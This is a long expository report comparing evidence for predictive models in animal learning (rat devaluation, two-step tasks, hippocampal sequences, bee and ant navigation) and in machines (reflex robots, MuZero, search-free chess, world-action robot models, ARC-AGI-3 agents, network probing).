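After long training, animals may keep working for a reward that has lost its value. In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned food with 100 lever presses pressed less once the food was devalued, while rats which had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing as before. Researchers usually interpret this as a model-based choice turning into a model-free habit. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reported the same pattern in mice with two levers. After short training, but not after extended training, the mice pressed less on the lever for the devalued reward.

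The amount of practice is only part of the explanation, though. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats trained to work for alcohol still pressed less when they had just been given plenty of it, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), by contrast, the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. The rats adjusted to devaluation after one session but soon stopped doing so, perhaps because the lever's arrival acted as a signal to press. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits in people, one of which tried to repeat the one earlier experiment in which three days of practice had apparently made people insensitive to devaluation.

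A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food may still know what the lever produces. The test measures whether that knowledge affects the rat's choice, so a negative result cannot show that the rat has lost the knowledge.

### One trial of the two-step task

Devaluation gives one informative test per animal. In the task Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed for *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, every trial is a small test of the same kind. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, and the one the person picks either pays money or does not. The chances of payment drift slowly, so people have to keep learning.

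Suppose somebody chooses A, lands on the blue screen, which is unusual, picks a symbol there and wins. Suppose also that every option had a value of 0.5 and that a win moves a value a fifth of the way towards 1. A simple model-free learner credits the first choice with the win, so A rises to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5, and it chooses A again. A model-based learner credits the symbol on the blue screen, which rises to 0.6, and then works out how likely each first choice is to lead there:

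$$A = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53, \qquad B = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

It switches to B, even though B was not the choice just rewarded, because B is the better way to reach the blue screen. The table shows which first choice each learner favours after each possible result of choosing A.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Pink screen, win | A | A |
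| Blue screen, win | A | B |
| Pink screen, no win | B | B |
| Blue screen, no win | B | A |

Seventeen people did about 200 trials each, and their choices had features of both columns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as in the model-free column, but this effect was smaller when they had reached the screen by the unusual route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two learners to each person's choices, the typical weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with purely model-free learning.

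### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues pointed out that a simple habit can produce the model-based column. The habit is to choose A after a win on the pink screen or no win on the blue screen, and to choose B after a win on blue or no win on pink. Someone who follows these rules needs to remember only the last result. A model-free learner can acquire them through practice, because a win on blue tends to mean that blue is currently likely to produce a win, which makes B a good choice.

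This habit depends only on the last trial, whereas a planner's values also reflect earlier ones, so researchers can tell them apart by analysing the effects of several past trials. A more sophisticated imitator is harder to detect. It keeps an estimate of which screen currently pays better, updates it after each result, and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if pink is better and B if blue is. In the terms used for the robot vacuum cleaner, it has a state representation and a reflexive policy, and it never works out where A or B would lead. In simulations its choices closely resembled a planner's, and researchers could distinguish the two only by fitting both in detail.

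These imitations matter most in simplified versions of the task designed for animals. In the original version, wins are such weak evidence about which screen is better that the four-rule habit produces choices that look only slightly like planning. The same randomness gives planning almost no advantage there. Simulated model-based learners won on 55.7% of trials and model-free learners on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. In the simplified version, model-based learners won on 64.9% and model-free learners on 59.4%, which gives an animal a reason to plan, but also a reason to find a habit that works equally well.

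One solution is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to blue. A fixed habit of choosing B after a win on blue then fails. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used this design with mice. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex carried predictions of which state an action would lead to, and switching the region off disrupted the animals' model-based choices but left simple learning from reward intact. This is stronger evidence than choices alone, because it connects an inner prediction with the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

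### What people think the task is

People normally receive long instructions before doing the two-step task. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave a simplified version without them to 67 healthy volunteers, who had to discover how it worked. In the first 300 trials, the volunteers tended to repeat choices that had led to wins, with no clear sign that they took the transitions into account. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 were detectably using a model-based strategy. Once the experimenters explained the structure, model-based choice increased strongly.

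Yet people had learned something about the transitions even in the first session, when they pressed the second key after about 400 milliseconds if the usual screen position lit up and about 514 milliseconds if the unusual one did. They were apparently prepared to respond to the likelier position, but they did not use this knowledge in their choices. A person can therefore have a prediction that guides one action but not another, and an experiment that recorded only choices would have missed it.

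Giving people better instructions has the opposite effect from giving them none. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) found that people who received more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, these instructions took the form of a story. Hare and Feher da Silva suggest that the well-known mixture of model-based and model-free choices may come partly from people who plan with a mistaken model. Someone who wrongly thinks that a symbol's position on the screen affects where it leads will make choices that look model-free to an analyst who assumes their model is correct. In an earlier version of the paper, Feher da Silva and Hare report that many participants misunderstood the task in important ways.

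Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues found that three such mistaken models all fitted their uninstructed volunteers worse than the standard models did, so confusion does not explain everything that looks model-free. But the 61 to 39 split describes people given particular instructions in a particular task, and it does not measure how much of human choice depends on a model.

### A stored summary of what follows

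Latent learning, devaluation and the two-step task share another weakness, which is that a learner can pass all three without planning step by step. It can instead store, for each state, how often it tends to visit every other state afterwards. Peter Dayan proposed this in 1993 and called it the successor representation. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) gives the definition:

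$$M(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s, s')\,R(s')$$

$M(s,s')$ is the expected number of visits to state $s'$ by a learner that starts in $s$ and behaves as usual. A visit $t$ steps later counts for $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later visits count for less. The learner can find the value $V(s)$ of a state without searching through possible routes, by multiplying each $M(s,s')$ by the reward $R(s')$ currently available in $s'$ and adding the results.

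A rat that has wandered through a maze without food would already have these entries. Once it found food in the goal box, every junction that usually led there would gain value. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) explains latent learning this way. Because the entries record where the animal usually went, what it learns without reward should depend on how it explored.

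A suitable test has to change where states lead. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes one. People first watch two sequences of pictures, for example 1, 3, 5, which ends with 10 points, and 2, 4, 6, which ends with 1 point. They learn to prefer starting at picture 1. They then see only the later parts, starting from pictures 3 and 4, with either the rewards swapped (5 now gives 1 point and 6 gives 10) or the transitions swapped (3 now leads to 6 and 4 to 5). Finally, they choose whether to start at 1 or 2, and the right answer in both cases is now 2.

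| | Rewards swapped | Transitions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free learner | Still prefers 1 | Still prefers 1 |
| Successor representation | Changes to 2 | Still prefers 1 |
| Full planner | Changes to 2 | Changes to 2 |

The model-free learner fails both times because it has not revisited the starting pictures. The learner with a successor representation has stored that picture 1 eventually leads to picture 5, so when 5 loses its value, 1 does too. But when picture 3 starts leading to 6, the stored entry for picture 1 still points to 5, and only another run from the start would correct it. The robot from the opening example would have the same trouble with the shut door, because it would still have the door recorded as leading to the bedroom.

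In an experiment with 58 people, preferences changed most after the rewards were swapped. They changed less after the transitions were swapped, but still much more than when nothing was swapped. People also took longer to answer after a change in transitions. The results fit a mixture of planning and a successor representation, but neither alone. A pure planner would adjust equally easily to both changes, while a pure successor representation would not respond to the change in transitions at all.

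A second experiment with a tree of rooms tested whether people simply find transitions harder to learn than rewards. After people had learned which way to go, a large reward appeared in an end room that they had not been choosing. Every door still led to the same room, but the best route through the middle room was now different. A stored record of where they usually ended up from the start would therefore be out of date, just as if the transitions had changed. People changed their first choice about as rarely as after a change in transitions, and less often than after a simple swap of rewards, which difficulty with learning transitions can't explain.

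The successor representation is a predictive model by the definition used here, since it gives the likely results of an action and the learner uses it to choose. But it cannot run a simulation, because it adds up visits to each state over all future steps without keeping their order. Its forecasts also assume that the learner will keep behaving as before.

### Running ahead in the hippocampus

None of these tests shows when the subject makes its predictions. A person could plan at the moment of choice, or could have revised the values of the options earlier, while learning or resting. In one brain-scanning experiment, twenty people did a two-step task whose stages showed faces, tools, body parts and scenes, each of which produces a recognisable pattern of brain activity. Model-based choices were associated with activity during the decision that matched the pictures further along the path.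 At least some of the prediction therefore seems to happen during the choice.

Many cells in a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. By recording from enough of these "place cells", researchers can work out where the rat is. Sometimes the cells fire for places where the rat is not. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported that when a rat paused at a fork, the cells fired in sequence for places further along one branch and then along the other, as if the rat were trying out both.

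Some findings support the idea that rats plan with these sequences. *Skipping ahead* (2021) notes that the sequences are missing on the first visit to a place and appear with experience, as expected if they are predictions. In an experiment described in *Wandering tales* (2013), rats learned which of 36 locations in an open arena held food and then returned to it from random places. Before the rats set off, their cells fired in the order of the route to the goal, even for routes they had not taken before, which a memory of past runs would not be enough to explain.

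Other findings fit less well. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus* (2022) reports that activity at a fork runs along one path at a time and may alternate between left and right, but that this alternation does not reliably predict which way the rat will go. In *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* (2021), sequences reached further towards the reward as rats learned where it was, on both correct and incorrect trials. Abraham Vollan and colleagues reported in 2025 that sequences also swing left and right in rats moving about an open space with no fork, and even extend into places the rats cannot enter. Alternation at a fork may therefore be a routine scan of the surroundings, which the rat may or may not use to decide.

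Experimenters have to interfere with the sequences to find out whether they guide choice. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues detected the short bursts of activity in which many sequences occur while a rat is awake, and cut them off with a small electric pulse. The rats were learning to visit the outer arms of a W-shaped track in alternation. They were worse than other rats at choosing the next outer arm, but returned to the centre just as well. Rats that received the same pulses shortly after the bursts did better. So the bursts matter for the choice, but the rat also had to remember which arm it had just left, and the pulses may have disrupted that memory rather than a forecast.

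Nick Robinson and colleagues went further in 2020 by switching particular cells on. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked for a reward at a certain spot. When they used light to activate a few of the cells that normally fired at that spot, the mice tended to lick in the wrong place. This shows that the animal uses place cells to represent its state, in this case its current location. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for prediction, which would mean inserting a false sequence of place-cell activity for the left branch, perhaps with food at its end, and showing that the rat then turns left.

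An animal may also need the hippocampus more for learning a layout than for using it. Duvelle and Grieves describe a small version of the shortcut maze in which rats whose hippocampus was damaged before training chose evenly among the paths, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged after training still took the shortcut more often than chance. The result is hard to interpret because the shortcut lay next to the familiar path. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) also reports that animals took new routes to a fixed goal without the hippocampus, which is supposed to plan such routes.

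### Do bees and ants have maps?

A desert ant looks for food along a winding path and then runs straight home over ground it may never have crossed. It does so by path integration, keeping a running total of the directions and distances it has travelled. An ant that has gone 30 metres east and 40 metres north, for example, runs 50 metres roughly south-west. If experimenters pick the ant up at the food and put it down elsewhere, it still runs the same distance in the same direction and searches where the nest would have been, which shows that it relies on this total.

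In 2006, Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested how changing the length of ants' steps affected their journey home. The researchers let ants walk 10 metres to food and then glued stilts to their legs. On the way back, the ants took their usual number of steps, but because each step was longer, they ran about 15 metres before they began to search for the nest. Ants with shortened legs stopped after about 6 metres. The ant therefore has a state representation of where the nest is, which it uses when the nest is out of sight. A map would have to contain more than that, such as how several places lie relative to each other.

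Shortcuts between two feeding places seem to need an internal map. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees heading for one site flew straight to it when he released them at another. According to Duvelle and Grieves, later teams could repeat this only when landmarks at one site were visible from the other, and then a bee can simply fly towards what it sees.

Holk Cruse and Wehner argued in 2011, in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, that insects could navigate without such a map even if they did take shortcuts. They built a simulated insect with a path integrator and a set of separate memories, each linking a landmark or a feeding place with a direction to travel. A motivation network selects which memory is active. Only the path integrator can use the simulated insect's position, and nothing in the network combines the places into one layout. The simulation still reproduced several behaviours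 that people had taken as evidence for cognitive maps.

An ant can take a new shortcut without a stored layout of its surroundings. Suppose one feeding place is 30 metres east of the nest and another is 40 metres north of the nest. At the first place, the ant's running total is 30 metres east. To reach the second, it can use feedback control, moving until its total matches the remembered value of 40 metres north. This takes it along a straight line to a point 30 metres west and 40 metres north of the first place, though it has never travelled between the two.

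In 2014 James Cheeseman and colleagues claimed to have ruled out explanations of this kind for honeybees. They caught bees that were about to fly home from a feeder and released them several hundred metres away. Bees moved like this first fly the route that would have taken them home from the feeder, find no hive, and then usually head for the real one. The researchers anaesthetised some of the bees for six hours, which set back their internal clocks. Bees work out compass directions from the sun and the time of day, so these bees made their first flight in the wrong direction. But they then got home about as fast and as directly as the bees that hadn't been anaesthetised. Stored compass directions would have misled them again, so Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that they had used a map of how landmarks were arranged.

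Allen Cheung and colleagues replied that the experiment had ruled out only one alternative to a map. A bee may remember what the surroundings looked like on earlier flights near the hive and move so that its current view comes to resemble the remembered one, which requires neither the sun nor a map. Cheeseman and colleagues answered that the flat skyline of their test field offered little for a bee to match, and that a map remained the best explanation. Both theories can explain the radar tracks, so the disagreement depends on how much a bee could see and recognise from each point.

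In 2023, Zhengwei Wang, Randolf Menzel and colleagues reduced the role of remembered views by testing bees that had never visited the feeder and so could not remember a view of it. The bees had instead followed the waggle dance, by which a returning forager indicates the direction and distance of food. When released elsewhere, they first flew the direction and distance indicated by the dance, then tended to search towards the feeder's actual location.

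Someone who thinks bees keep separate memories could still argue that a bee which recognised the release area might combine two directions, the way home from there and the way from home to the food. But the bee would then be combining directions learned at different times and from different sources, one of them from another bee, to reach a place it had never seen. Cruse and Wehner's network keeps such memories separate, and if an animal can combine directions in this way, some biologists would already call them a simple map.

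## Machines built with and without a predictive model

Engineers can build one version of a machine with a predictive model and one without, and compare them. Researchers can't do the same with a bee, because they can't remove its internal map, if it has one. A model could help a machine in three ways: it could let the machine learn more from the same experience, choose better actions, or adapt to goals it was never trained on. The comparisons so far most consistently support the benefit to learning. The benefit when choosing actions is large in some tasks and close to zero in others. A model has helped with new goals only where the rest of the system could use it.

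### Robots made of reflexes

In the 1980s, Brooks's laboratory at MIT tested how much a robot could do without a central model. An early robot, Allen, had a ring of sonar sensors and three layers of control, each of which produced a complete behaviour. The lowest layer kept Allen away from things by treating each sonar echo as a push, stronger for nearer objects, and moving the robot in the direction of the combined pushes. Allen therefore backed away from anyone who approached. The second layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds. The third looked for distant open space, headed for it, and used wheel rotation to check its progress. This heading replaced the random one, but the pushes still applied, so Allen went around obstacles on the way. It could cross a busy room, but nobody could send it to a particular room because it had no internal representation of rooms.

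Jonathan Connell's robot Herbert, from the same laboratory, went round offices collecting empty drinks cans. A laser scanner found can-shaped objects and steered the robot until it stood in front of one. The arm then began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any signal that a can was there, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert carried on as though it had found the can itself. Because Herbert stored no model of the office, it had no information that could go out of date, but it also could not go back for a can it had passed earlier.

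Maja Matarić's later robot, Toto, could also go to a chosen place, using a map. As it followed walls and corridors, it stored each one as a landmark in a separate small module, linked to the modules for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a person activated the module for that place. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour, and Toto moved in the direction the activation came from. Brooks counted Toto as an example of his approach because no central planner used the map. But Toto chose its way using links that recorded which place follows which, so it had a modest predictive model.

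Randall Beer simulated even simpler creatures. One could move only left and right while an object fell towards it, and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It had seven distance sensors, five inner neurons and two motor neurons. Beer found the connection strengths by artificial evolution, keeping and varying the networks that did best. The best creature moved under the object, swept from side to side, and then stayed or moved away. The sweeping mattered because round and pointed edges change the sensor readings differently.

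Beer's neurons had some memory, since their activity took time to fade. Eduardo Izquierdo-Torres and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, removed this memory, so that each output depended only on the present input. Their creatures could still tell objects apart. A creature's position depends on what it sensed earlier and affects what it senses next, so its position partly serves as a memory. However, the network has no input for a goal, so researchers would have to evolve it again to make it catch diamonds instead.

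Some tasks need no predictive model, since these machines did them without one. We don't know how much a model would have helped, because nobody built a second Herbert with one and tested both in the same offices.

### Taking the planning out of MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), made such a comparison possible. It learns to play a game without being given the rules. One part of its network turns its observations into a string of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third part estimates how good the situation is in any hidden state and which actions look promising (the policy). Before each move, MuZero uses these parts to simulate many sequences of actions, and tends to choose the action that this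 search explored most. It also trains the policy to imitate the search's result, so that the policy's first guess is better next time.

MuZero's hidden state need not resemble the game, because MuZero is trained to predict rewards, values and good moves rather than what the screen will look like. Its learned model is still predictive in the sense used here, and it is detachable because it can run for several steps without any new observation.

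Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed the search from some parts of this process but not others. They tested the effect on eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a small board, and simulated bodies that had to run, stand or swing upright. In the table, 0% is an untrained policy's score and 100% is the full program's.

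| Where the program used deep search | Median score across tasks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked one step ahead to learn) | 46.7% |
| Only to work out what the policy should imitate | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Everywhere, including the final test | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from search during training. Search found better moves than the policy would have chosen, which gave the policy better examples to imitate, and playing those moves led to situations that were more useful to learn from. A program trained this way could then act without search and lose only about ten points, though the loss varied a lot between tasks. Searching before each action was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where a jointed pendulum has to swing itself up, but made little difference in most other tasks.

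Programs that searched only two steps ahead during training still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may require less reasoning than people assume. The lowest-scoring version they tested still used the model for one step, so its score is not a purely model-free result.

A common argument for models is that they let an agent cope with unfamiliar situations. To test this, the researchers trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game, then put it in new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly, and beyond 125 simulated sequences per move it made the results worse because small prediction errors built up. Searching with the game itself instead of the learned model, so that every prediction was correct, helped more, but the scores still levelled off far below those of a program trained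 directly on the new mazes.

A perfect model was not enough because the search also relies on the program's estimates of how good each situation is, and these came from the old mazes. Bad estimates also made the program's performance collapse when the researchers had it examine all its possible actions evenly, instead of concentrating on those its policy favoured. In Sokoban, with five possible actions, it did much worse than with no search at all. Suppose the policy strongly favours one push, and the program has hardly ever tried the other four actions. If it overrates just one of those four, an even search will choose it. The planning vacuum cleaner at the start of this report did not have this problem, because its flat was small enough for it to follow every route to the end.

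*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, treats MuZero as history, though it lists successors that handle chance events, more complicated actions and learning from less data. Researchers have moved on to studying what planning contributes in robots and language models.

### Chess from a single look at the board

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without search, which had long seemed indispensable. Each network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

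The network learned from estimates made by Stockfish 16, an engine that searches. Stockfish evaluated every legal move in every position from 10 million games, 15 billion evaluations in all. At roughly a twentieth of a second per move, that would have taken one computer about 8,864 days. So the network plays without searching, but it learned from the results of Stockfish's searches. This resembles MuZero with the search switched off after training.

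Because the network did not look ahead, it could fail to finish a won game, switching between plans when several moves all seemed almost certain to win. In such cases, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves. The network also saw only the current position, so it needed outside help to avoid drawing by repetition.

*Stop Regressing* (2024) improved how the network learned from the same evaluations. On chess puzzles, this closed the gap with a version of AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, that ran 400 simulations per move. Better training made up for a fair amount of search during play, at least in puzzles, which are short and have a definite answer.

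Chess networks that play without search are still very strong in 2026. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. BT4 also learned from search, by playing against itself. But the strongest engines still search during play, and *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) ranks one of them, Stockfish 17, first. A chess program can therefore beat almost every human without running a predictive model during play, but running one still helps against other machines.

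These results concern search that a programmer wrote as a separate step. The network may still look ahead within its own calculations, and researchers have found signs that some chess and Sokoban networks do.

### Robots that predict what they will see

Robot arms now provide the most direct comparisons. A vision-language-action model starts as a network trained on pictures and text. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, and it learns to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A world-action model starts as a network that generates video, and learns to predict upcoming camera images as well as movements. The main argument for world-action models, given in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), is that the recorded movements are the only part of a vision-language-action model's training that teaches it physics.

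*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that DreamZero, a world-action model with 14 billion parameters, made more than twice as much progress as the best vision-language-action models when controlling real robots on new tasks and in new surroundings. It also adapted to a new robot using 30 minutes of data from that robot. In another test, 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, without data on their movements, improved its performance on unfamiliar tasks by more than 42%.

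Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, found that neither kind of model was better overall. Their own world-action model succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts with a real arm (82.5%), against 66 (55%) for π0.5, a leading vision-language-action model. In simulation, the predicting models tended to do better on tasks like those in their training, but worse when the conditions changed. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the camera angle, lighting, background and other features of a set of simulated tasks called LIBERO, a vision-language-action model called StarVLA scored 74.1% and a world-action model called Fast-WAM scored 51.5%. Neither had any general training on robot data beforehand. Wang and colleagues think that errors build up when a network predicts a long stretch of video in unfamiliar conditions.

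These results seem to contradict DreamZero's, but the two kinds of model start from different networks and often learn from different data, so no such comparison isolates the effect of prediction. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) examined behaviour as well as scores, and found that world-action models often made more progress towards the right object and disturbed other objects less. Its comparison has the same limitation, and the paper describes its evidence as associative.

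### Prediction during training only

To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers have to keep the network and the data the same. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Fast-WAM's network in three ways on the same recordings. One version learned only the movements, another also learned to generate the video that followed, and the third also learned to predict a compressed description of the coming images. Once trained, all three versions produced movements without generating or predicting any images.

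| What the network learned | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Movements only | 95.3% | 45.6% |
| Movements and future video | 97.0% | 55.3% |
| Movements and a description of future images | 98.2% | 64.5% |

Learning to predict therefore improved a policy that no longer made the predictions. To test whether any extra training on images would have helped as much, Yu and colleagues had the network predict a description of the current image instead, and its success rate on LIBERO-Plus stayed at 44.6%. With a second network, describing the current image raised the rate from 61.4% to 69.7%, but describing a future image raised it to 80.0%. Prediction also raised a vision-language network's success rate from 77.0% to 81.1%, so the benefit does not depend on starting from a video generator.

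The most likely explanation is that a network that has learned to predict picks out more of what matters in the present image, such as which objects are about to move. That would give it a better state representation, which it uses without simulating anything. *PreWAM* (2026) similarly reports that prediction during training made little difference to the accuracy of a robot's movements when the camera images were clean, but generally reduced the loss of accuracy when the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or colour. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026) reports gains of up to 13 percentage points on real robots from a design that also drops the prediction after training.

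### Prediction at the moment of acting

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested whether dropping the prediction makes performance worse. They trained two versions of the same network on the same recordings, and both learned to predict video. In one version, the part that produces movements had access to the part that predicts the future. In the other, it received only the network's representation of the present image. The researchers tested both versions in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. They measured success rates in simulation and, on the real robot, the average share of each task's steps completed.

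| Test | Simulation: future read | Simulation: present only | Real robot: future read | Real robot: present only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Changed surroundings | 67.7% | 53.8% | 68.3% | 25.2% |
| Fewer demonstrations | 97.0% | 88.5% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| New task, no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 0% |
| New task, after video of it | 69.9% | 5.9% | 68.9% | 10.0% |

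The machines with and without a predictive model performed almost equally well on familiar tasks, so testing only those would not have justified the computing time that prediction takes. They differed in all the other comparisons. When trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 200, the real robot that used predictions completed nearly twice as much of its tasks as the one that didn't. This is good evidence that a model lets a machine learn from less data.

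The last two rows concern new goals. Neither version could do much with a task it had never seen, so having a model did not by itself enable a machine to do new things. Watching video of the task helped enormously, but only for the version that could read the predicted future. The design accounts for some of this gap. The video contained no robot movements, so it could train only the part that predicts, and the other version had a much narrower connection from that part to the arms. Still, a predictive model offers this way of learning. People have recorded far more video of tasks than robot movements, and a machine that works out its movements from a predicted future can learn from that video.

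A video generator of this kind starts with random noise and turns it into images over a series of steps, ten in this case. When Zhou and colleagues stopped it after the first step, while the images were still noise, the robot did almost as well. The other nine steps added less than two percentage points in any test. They then trained a version that always takes only one step. It scored 79.5% in changed surroundings and needed about a quarter of the computing time of the version that generates full video. But when they trained versions with blanks in place of the noise, success on new tasks fell from 97.2% to 9.8% in one set of simulated tasks. The network's processing in the first step evidently helps the robot, but there is no sign that the network needs to generate the full video.

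It is also unclear how much these networks' information about the future affects the machine's movements. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that the effect is weak in existing designs, and adds layers to the network to strengthen it.

World-action models predict one future, in which the task goes as instructed, and produce the movements that fit it. Unlike the planner in the flat, they don't ordinarily compare the results of different actions. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a robot that does. A language model proposes actions, a video model predicts the result of each, and the robot searches for the best. This full planner did better than a version that used the same language model, method of proposing actions and robot controller, but carried out the proposals directly. The simpler version lacked both the predicted results and the search for improved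 actions, so the gain comes from the two together. Prediction would be of little use for choosing between actions without some such search.

### Unfamiliar games and hidden mazes

ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to new rules with a set of small video games that come without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve all of the games and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both Astra results, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head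 Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Some of the successful systems did write a model of the game. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, notes that language-model agents can solve much of ARC-AGI-3 by building compact "executable world models", and cites work by Rodionov. Such a model is a computer program that takes a situation in the game and an action and returns the next situation. An agent can check the program against what has already happened, correct it, and then try out moves in it without using up any in the real game. This is a very clear case of Craik's small-scale model, since the agent wrote the program and people can read it.

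The November scores don't show whether Fable and Astra worked in this way. A language model can also reason in words about what a move would do, or try things and remember what worked. The same model scored 70.3% in one set-up and 100% in another, so the set-up matters a lot, but either one could have involved prediction. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that an explicit model is one way to master unfamiliar rules. Testing whether it is the only way would require running the same agent with and without permission to build such a model.

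Training on prediction seems to help language-model agents as well as robots. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, websites, phones and other software. Given a command, it predicts what the computer will return. Its developers let other agents practise on computers simulated by the model, and could make the simulations harder, for example by returning incomplete search results. Practising this way led to larger gains than practising on real systems alone. The developers also used learning to predict as a first stage in training an agent, which improved its results on seven benchmarks. Some of that improvement may have come simply from seeing more terminals and websites. The developers cite the theorem by Richens and colleagues in support, but the theorem would apply equally to an agent that had skipped this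 stage.

Potapov considers ARC-AGI-3 too easy in one respect, because the player can see most of what matters. In his own test, an agent moves through a small maze it cannot see. It has to find a key, a treasure chest and the exit, and learns about walls only by walking into them. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the agent along and pits that move it elsewhere. In five-by-four mazes with all these features, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40%, although both had the full record of their moves. When Potapov told them to write notes to themselves before each move, the rates rose to 60% and 70%. Smaller models gained nothing from taking notes.

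Potapov concludes that the models were not working out the contents of the notes internally. His evidence is weak, because he did only a few runs and because writing notes also lets a model do more computation before it moves. The notes typically recorded where the agent was, what it had explored, where the chest was and where it planned to go next. Most of that describes the present state of the maze, so the agents may have improved by keeping better track of where things were, without getting better at predicting how a river or pit would affect them.

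## What is found inside trained neural networks

MuZero's designers built a part to hold its predictive model, so they know where the model is. Most networks have no such part. They learn to produce moves, directions or words, and any model they contain formed during training, not by design. Researchers can look for such a model more directly than they could in an animal, because they can read every number inside a network and change any of them while it runs.

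### Reading and changing inner activity

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its inner activity. Suppose a network controls the vacuum cleaner, and one layer produces 500 numbers. To find out whether these contain information about the bedroom, a researcher records them thousands of times, noting each time whether the bedroom is clean. The researcher then trains a probe, a simple function that predicts from the 500 numbers whether the bedroom is clean. The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs "clean" if the total is above a threshold. If the probe is right on occasions that weren't used to train it, the layer encodes the state of the bedroom.

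The network might still ignore that information. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) therefore also ask for evidence from interventions that the network uses it. The researcher shifts the 500 numbers until the probe's answer changes from "dirty" to "clean", then lets the network continue. If the robot now parks instead of going to the bedroom, the layer works like the one-bit memory that an engineer could flip. Millière and Buckner add a test for cases where the network does something wrong. The researcher checks whether the probe reads a wrong value, corrects that value, and sees whether the behaviour improves. If it does, the network had probably misrepresented the situation.

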